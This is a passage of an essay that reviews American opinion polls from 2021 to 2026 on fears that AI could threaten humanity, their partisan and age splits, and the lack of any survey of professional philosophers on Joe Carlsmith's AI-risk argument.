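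Other polls give much higher figures. Android Central (2025) reported that most Americans polled by YouGov for Yahoo in October 2025 thought AI was likely to destroy humanity one day. That is about twice the share in The Argument's poll, and opinion probably did not halve in the seven months between the polls. In the Yahoo poll, 61 per cent thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence. At least a tenth of the respondents must have held both views, which is consistent if they expected people to use AI to destroy humanity.

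Pollsters asked again about AI's threat to humanity after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared eight days later. At the end of the month, 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This result does not show a rise from YouGov's 45 per cent, because a potential threat to survival need not end the human race.

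Quinnipiac's other results suggest less change. In September, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Many Americans who fear for human survival therefore worry more about people misusing AI than about losing control of it.

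YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. Another YouGov poll that month, in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Liberals and conservatives could hear the same warnings, so the split probably has more to do with which politicians and companies they trust than with the arguments about AI risk.

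The longest series of polls is about AI in general. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37 per cent in 2021, 38 per cent in 2022 and 52 per cent in 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. Almost all of the rise came soon after ChatGPT's release. Among adults under 30, however, the share kept rising, from 42 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2026. Work may be part of the reason, since 73 per cent of them expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

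### What nobody has asked philosophers

None of these surveys sampled professional philosophers as a group. Müller and Bostrom's survey, the oldest, comes closest because 43 of its respondents had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. On average, they put the probability of existential catastrophe at 18 per cent, but both philosophers and AI researchers attend such conferences, and the answers are more than a decade old. The 2020 PhilPapers survey, the best-known poll of the profession, included a question about whether future AI systems could be conscious but none about whether AI might end humanity.

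Without a survey of this kind, the growth in papers and jobs does not show whether philosophers have come to believe in the danger. A philosopher who puts the total risk at one in a thousand might still write about one of Joe Carlsmith's premises because it is interesting, while another who puts it at one in five might never publish on it. Several well-known philosophers signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but nobody knows how many of their colleagues would have refused.

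A useful survey would contact everyone in a random sample of philosophy departments and ask how probable they find each of Carlsmith's premises and the argument as a whole. It could show whether philosophers who doubt the conclusion mostly reject the same premise, and whether those who work on AI answer differently from those who do not. If the specialists were more worried, studying the argument might have convinced them, or worried people might have chosen to study it. Researchers would have to survey the same philosophers before and after they took up the subject to find out which explanation was right.
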